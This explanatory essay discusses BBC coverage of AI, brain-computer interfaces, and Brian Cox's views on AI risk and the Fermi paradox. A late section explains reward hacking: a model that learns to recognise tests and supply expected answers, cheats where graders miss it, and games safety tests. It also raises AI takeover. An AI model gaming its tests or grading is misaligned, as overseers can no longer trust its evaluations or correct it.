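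That month, the first day of the summit at Bletchley Park included a round-table discussion entirely about losing control of advanced AI, according to the UK government's summary, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The BBC could have invited someone who had taken part in that discussion, or who had signed the extinction statement and could defend it. Instead, one of the two experts it invited had just argued in print that existential risk was the wrong reason to regulate AI.

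The panel probably spent a few minutes at most on existential risk, and Devlin probably argued against the idea. A comedian or presenter may have raised it, as people tend to when discussing AI. But nobody on the panel was known for arguing that AI poses such a risk, and the case would have been hard to make properly in a 43-minute discussion with so many other questions to answer.

### "Mind-reading Computers" (November 2025)

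Two years later the show looked at AI as a component in a medical device. The BBC describes *Mind-reading Computers* (2025) as being about *brain-computer interfaces*, implanted or wearable devices that could restore movement, speech or sight, "or even to decode thoughts themselves". Luke Bashford studies implanted interfaces at Newcastle University. Anne Vanhoestenberghe, a professor of implantable devices, runs a facility for making them at King's College London. In the MaRS podcast *Could brain-computer interfaces lead to a new era of healing?*, she is excited that the technology is moving from research into commercial products and hopes it will change the lives of disabled people.

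A lecture at Gresham College describes a simple case, a monkey called Pager that played the video game *Pong*. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, had placed more than 2,000 electrodes in the parts of Pager's brain that control the hand and arm. The process had three steps:

1. Pager played with a joystick while the electrodes recorded the activity of the nearby neurons.
2. An algorithm learned which patterns of activity went with which movements of the joystick.
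3. The researchers disconnected the joystick, and the algorithm predicted the movements from brain activity alone.

In the simplest kind of decoder, the predicted speed of the paddle is a weighted sum,

v = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is how fast one neuron is firing and each w is how much that neuron counts. Machine learning finds the weights. A neuron that fires when the hand moves up gets a positive weight, one that fires when it moves down gets a negative weight, and one that has nothing to do with the movement gets a weight near zero. Nobody has to know beforehand what any of the neurons does. A paralysed person can't supply joystick data, so researchers ask them to try to follow a moving target, or to imagine it, and train the decoder on that.

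Speech takes an extra stage. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (2024), by Nicholas Card and colleagues, describes a system using 256 electrodes implanted in a 45-year-old man whom motor neurone disease had left almost unable to speak intelligibly. When he tried to talk, a neural network estimated which speech sounds he was attempting, and language models turned the sounds into the most likely words. A computer then read the words out in an imitation of his former voice. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the system got 97.5 per cent of words right over more than eight months. He communicated at about 32 words a minute, perhaps a fifth the speed of ordinary conversation.

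The language models help by predicting which words are likely to come next. But a model that guesses when the signal is weak may produce a fluent sentence that the patient never meant. This could do harm, especially if the sentence is taken as his consent to an operation or a change to his will.

Card's patient was trying to speak, so the computer was decoding an attempted movement more than a private thought. Silent thought is harder to decode. At the Caltech laboratory where Bashford had been a postdoctoral researcher, Sarah Wandelt and colleagues (2024) asked two paralysed people to say one of eight words silently. Their decoder identified the right word 79 per cent of the time for one participant but only 23 per cent for the other, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Both participants had electrodes in their brains and were co-operating.

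The BBC also promised a discussion of the ethics of cognitive enhancement. The risks of brain surgery may be justified for someone who cannot speak, but they are much harder to justify for a healthy person who wants a better memory. Wearable devices avoid surgery but pick up a much weaker signal through the skull. The New Statesman (2024) reported that Cogitat, a company that came out of Imperial College London, was developing wearable interfaces that use AI to interpret brain data.

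Wearable devices may raise privacy questions long before anyone can read thoughts. In TED's *Can AI read your mind?* (2024), the legal scholar Nita Farahany helps to describe an office in 2035 where employees wear earbuds, issued by their employer, that track their stress levels. The earbuds would not need to decode words for a manager to see who was struggling. Unlike Card's patient, who chose his implant, employees may not feel free to refuse the earbuds.

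## What has Cox himself said about machine intelligence and its risks?

Cox's clearest published statements about AI come from outside the BBC. He thinks people could in principle build an artificial brain, and that science is nowhere near explaining consciousness. He counts AI, along with nuclear and biological weapons, among the technologies that might destroy a civilisation, and he mainly blames politics for failing to keep up with them. The Scottish actor Brian Cox has also talked about AI, so a headline that uses the name may refer to the actor.

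### What he has said on the BBC

There seems to be no published statement of Cox's own view of AI from *The Infinite Monkey Cage* or any other BBC programme. His quotable BBC remarks are about how rare civilisations may be and how easily ours could end.

In October and November 2014, Cox presented *Human Universe*, a five-part BBC Two series with an episode on whether we are alone. In 2017 he advised the writer of *Hard Sun*, a BBC drama about an approaching apocalypse, on how likely various catastrophes were and whether anyone would get five years' notice. In the BBC's *Interview with Professor Brian Cox* that year, he said we would most likely "wipe ourselves out by being stupid". The prospect didn't scare him, and he thought it showed how lucky we are to exist.

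In October 2021 he launched another BBC Two series, *Universe*. According to Mind Matters' *Physicist* (2021), he warned world leaders before the COP26 climate summit that destroying our civilisation could be a disaster for the whole galaxy, which might contain no other intelligent beings. In May 2022 he guessed on BBC One's *Sunday Morning* that microbes might be common but that "things like us may be extremely rare", according to The Independent.

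None of these remarks is about AI. In the 2017 interview, Cox gave no example of what he meant by stupidity. The word could cover a reckless AI company as well as a nuclear war, so the interview would be easy to quote as a warning about machines. In 2021 he was talking to politicians about the climate.

Cox has also chaired several public discussions of AI outside the BBC, much as he does on the radio. The Royal Society's *Brian Cox presents Science Matters* (2017) advertised an evening on whether to worry about an AI takeover or about more imminent problems. Cox moderated a panel of five experts, and Lizzie Riach (2017), who reviewed the event for the student newspaper *Felix*, came away from their discussion thinking that nobody was close to building the humanoid robot in the film *Ex Machina*. In December 2018 he chaired another panel, in the 2,000-seat Barbican Hall. The Royal Society's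 *Brian Cox and Jim al-Khalili to host final You and AI events* (2018) announced it as a frank discussion of the technology's potential and pitfalls.

He also chairs the Francis Crick Institute's podcast, *A Question of Science*. The panel for *Can We Harness A.I. For Good?*, an episode released in October 2025, included Adrian Weller, who works on safe and ethical AI at the Alan Turing Institute, and the novelist Jeanette Winterson. The audience asked them how anyone could control AI, and whether it creates new problems or amplifies old ones. Cox has therefore heard a good deal of expert argument about AI, but his own opinions are easier to find in interviews.

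### How capable will AI become?

Cox approaches machine intelligence as a physicist, by asking what the laws of nature forbid. In 2018 or 2019, he joined a panel at VMworld, a technology conference in Barcelona, to discuss whether anyone could build a general-purpose AI as intelligent as a person. Computer Weekly's *Professor Brian Cox discusses aliens and the risks of tech advances* quotes him as saying that "in principle, there is no reason why we can't build an artificial brain".

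This is a reasonable answer to people who think machine intelligence is impossible, because the brain is a physical object and no known law prevents another physical object from doing the same things. But it doesn't indicate when a machine might do them. Cox uses the same phrase about interstellar travel in Big Think's *Why alien civilizations may bloom and die unseen*, an interview from after COP26. He sees no reason in principle why we could not do it, and thinks it might take 1,000 years or 100,000.

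By 2025 Cox was talking about AI as something societies already had to deal with. Provoke.fm's *Summarized Transcript of EPISODE 609 of Breaking Banks* reproduces an interview he gave that year to the podcast *The Futurists*. He said that our ability to understand nature and use that understanding was growing extremely rapidly, if not exponentially. He thought that if we reached 2050 intact, AI, quantum computing and space travel could eventually make us an interstellar and "pretty much" immortal civilisation. The transcript does not label the speakers, but Cox also seems to be the one who says that AI will change the job market and asks whether governments should tax robot labour.

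Cox is also enthusiastic about some current uses of AI. Times Higher Education's *Brian Cox* (2024) reports a speech to university leaders in which he suggested explaining how science works with either the search for the Higgs boson or AI in medical research, "which is more useful".

### Could a machine be conscious?

At VMworld, Cox said that consciousness was a hard problem because we do not know how it works. He still held this view in November 2025, when he opened the Francis Crick Institute discussion of consciousness by saying that we are nowhere near a theory of how experience arises from physical processes in the brain.

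A member of the audience asked whether *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can, might become conscious, and how we would know. Cox connected this with the Turing test and put it more bluntly: "we've got an AGI sat there, how do we decide?" He got four different answers:

- Steve Fleming thought that people would eventually be right to call such systems conscious, though not yet. If consciousness is something a system does, then a machine that does it is conscious, just as a program that beats you at chess is really playing chess.
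- Katharina Schmack, a psychiatrist, expected AI to fall somewhere in between. Viruses reproduce but have no metabolism of their own, and biologists manage without deciding whether they are alive.
- Anil Seth thought conscious AI extremely unlikely, for the reasons he gives in his essay.
- Alex O'Connor, who hosts a philosophy podcast, wondered what exactly would be conscious. ChatGPT can sympathise with one user's bad day while it celebrates another's good one, so either it feels both at once or each conversation has a mind of its own.

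Cox did not say which of them he agreed with, but he pressed Seth. Seth had warned that people who credit chatbots with feelings become psychologically vulnerable, and may end up caring more about "a hunk of silicon and code" than about animals or other people. Cox pointed out that this moral argument assumes the machines are not conscious. Seth agreed, and said he could not be certain that they are not.

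If the assumption is false, caring about the machine would not be a mistake, and ignoring it might be a serious one. Part of Seth's warning would still hold, because a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user is dangerous whether or not it feels anything.

Cox's belief that an artificial brain is possible doesn't commit him to believing that chatbots are conscious. Someone could accept that a complete physical copy of a brain, perhaps one made of living cells, would be conscious and still doubt that a language model on silicon chips is anything like it.

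### Does Cox think AI is the great filter?

Cox has named AI as a possible reason why we see no aliens, though apparently never on the BBC. The idea starts from a question the physicist Enrico Fermi asked in passing: where is everybody, given that the Milky Way has about 400 billion stars and is more than ten billion years old?

Cox told Big Think that distance alone is a poor explanation for why we haven't seen other civilisations, because a civilisation could send machines. An AI probe could fly to a nearby star, build a copy of itself and send the copy on. If the number of probes kept doubling, after 39 doublings there would be more probes than stars in the galaxy. Cox estimates that they could cover the Milky Way within about a hundred million years, a short time compared with the galaxy's age.

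A *great filter* is a step so hard to pass that it would explain why nobody has done this. At VMworld, Cox said that about one star in 20 in our galaxy has Earth-like planets, which suggests at least 20 billion such planets. Let a be the chance that one of them produces a civilisation like ours, and b the chance that such a civilisation goes on to spread across the galaxy. The expected number that spread is

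20,000,000,000 × a × b

We see no other civilisations, so the number that arise and survive is probably not much more than one. Either the chance that a planet produces a civilisation (a) or the chance that a civilisation then avoids being destroyed or stopped (b) must therefore be tiny, and both may be. If a is about one in 20 billion, the filter is in our past and our prospects could be excellent. If one in a thousand of the 20 billion planets produces a civilisation, there have been 20 million civilisations, so b can be no more than about one in 20 million and something ahead of us destroys or stops almost every civilisation.

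At VMworld, Cox said that acquiring nuclear weapons and AI might mean that civilisations do not last long enough. He gave Big Think a longer list, which added biological weapons and, more tentatively, "a lack of control of AI". He doesn't always include AI. In March 2025, Earnshaw, on the news site LADbible, quoted a YouTube video in which Cox said that we were approaching a filter, through war or damage to the planet.

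Cox's own guess, which he repeatedly calls a guess, is that the filter is behind us. Life on Earth began about 3.8 billion years ago, but it consisted of single cells for most of the next three billion years. All plants and animals are made of complex cells with a nucleus, and as far as biologists can tell, that kind of cell evolved only once. Getting from the first cell to a civilisation took almost four billion years. If a typical planet needed four times as long, that would be longer than the universe has existed. Cox therefore expects the Milky Way to contain plenty of microbes but only one civilisation.

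If he is right, the absence of aliens is no evidence either way about the danger of AI, because there have been no other civilisations for AI to destroy. It could still destroy ours, but the evidence for that would have to come from studying AI itself.

Others take the possibility more seriously. One researcher, who also wrote *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact* for The Conversation, argued in the journal *Acta Astronautica* that superintelligence might prevent most life from ever becoming spacefaring. Cox's self-copying probes make this harder to believe, because an AI that wiped out its makers might launch the probes itself, and then we should expect to see the AI instead. AI can explain the silence only if it destroys civilisations and then nearly always fails to spread, perhaps because the AI and its makers destroy each other in a war.

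### Politics and technology

Cox worries most about government. An early version of his argument appeared in the Sunday Times in 2016, the year that the New Statesman gives for it. HuffPost UK's *Brian Cox Explains Why He Thinks We'll Never Find Aliens* quotes him from that interview as saying that it may be "not possible to run a world that has the power to destroy itself". He gave a fuller version on *The Futurists*, which goes roughly as follows:

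1. As a civilisation advances, its technology becomes more powerful, and eventually powerful enough to wreck it.
2. Some of the effects cross borders whatever anyone's politics. A satellite passes over Britain for 15 or 20 minutes and is then above another country. Climate change and pandemics are global in the same way.
3. No country can manage such effects alone. Governments therefore need worldwide agreements on some matters, and have to work out which matters they can leave to individual nations.
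4. Political institutions have not kept up. Cox thinks we still organise ourselves almost as if the internet did not exist, and cannot even deal with social media.
5. Our technical and creative abilities are therefore "running ahead of our political abilities". If politics catches up, we have the brightest of futures. If it does not, we may not survive.

He clearly means this to apply to AI, which he named among the powerful technologies that aren't confined by borders. He may not have mentioned the alignment problem, though. Provoke.fm's summary lists "AGI alignment" among the subjects on which he wants global co-operation, but in the full transcript the phrase looks like an interruption by the host, Brett King.

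The fourth step is the most doubtful. Cox told Big Think that we had come close to destroying ourselves several times, as in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that we seem "completely incapable" of regulating biological weapons and AI. That is an exaggeration. A treaty has banned biological weapons since 1975, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the European Union passed a law on AI in 2024. However, Cox's argument requires only one political failure if a technology can end civilisation.

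### Would better politics be enough?

Cox told *The Futurists* that he could see no current danger that nature makes impossible to prevent. An enormous comet approaching from the outer solar system would be such a danger. He said our actual problems are political and sociological, so people ought to be able to solve them. He admitted that this might be naive, and that a historian might tell him politics is more complicated than quantum mechanics.

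AI may also pose a problem that is within our control and isn't political. Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

Suppose developers reward a model whenever a program it writes passes a set of tests. A good program earns the reward, but so does one that recognises the tests and supplies the expected answers. Training strengthens whatever earned the reward, so it can teach the model to cheat. A more capable model can cheat in ways its graders miss, and even an honest and united world government would face the same difficulty.

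Cox could reply that, unlike a comet, a dangerous AI exists only if somebody builds it. A well-governed world could fund research on the problem and refuse to train more powerful models until researchers had solved it. The technical problem would be real, but it would lead to catastrophe only if there were also a political failure.

This reply is right about the value of delay, but governments would still have to know when it was safe to continue. They would presumably test the models, and a model that has learned to game its grading might game those tests too. Governments could ban such models permanently, but that would sacrifice much of the future Cox hopes for, which he expects AI to help bring about. Good politics could allow time to solve the technical problem, but the technical work would still have to be done.

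### What does he want done?

Cox's main proposal is international agreement, and he hopes that space will get governments into the habit of reaching it. He told *The Futurists* that countries will have to agree on traffic rules for orbit, and that the International Space Station shows they can co-operate. AI is a harder case because a government or company might gain a great deal by secretly training a more powerful model. In orbit, by contrast, countries can track each other's satellites, and everyone with satellites loses if orbits become too dangerous to use.

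He also thinks people cannot hand their moral decisions to machines. At VMworld he used the example of a driverless car that has to protect either its driver or a pedestrian. Programmers can tell it to always protect the driver, but somebody has to make that choice beforehand, whereas a human driver would never have had to think about it.

In 2017 Cox told the BBC that understanding nature was our only insurance policy. Frost (2026) reports in the Radio Times article *Brian Cox says "everybody owns science"* that Cox still cites the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that sharing scientific knowledge was the only defence against a collapse of civilisation. Cox was talking about science as a whole, but voters who understand AI would presumably find it easier to judge what politicians and companies tell them about it.

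In autumn 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Is AI the Real Threat?*, Cox found AI-generated videos in which a fake version of him made false claims about an alien spacecraft, and complained that YouTube was taking too long to remove them. YouTube could remove such videos faster without an international agreement.
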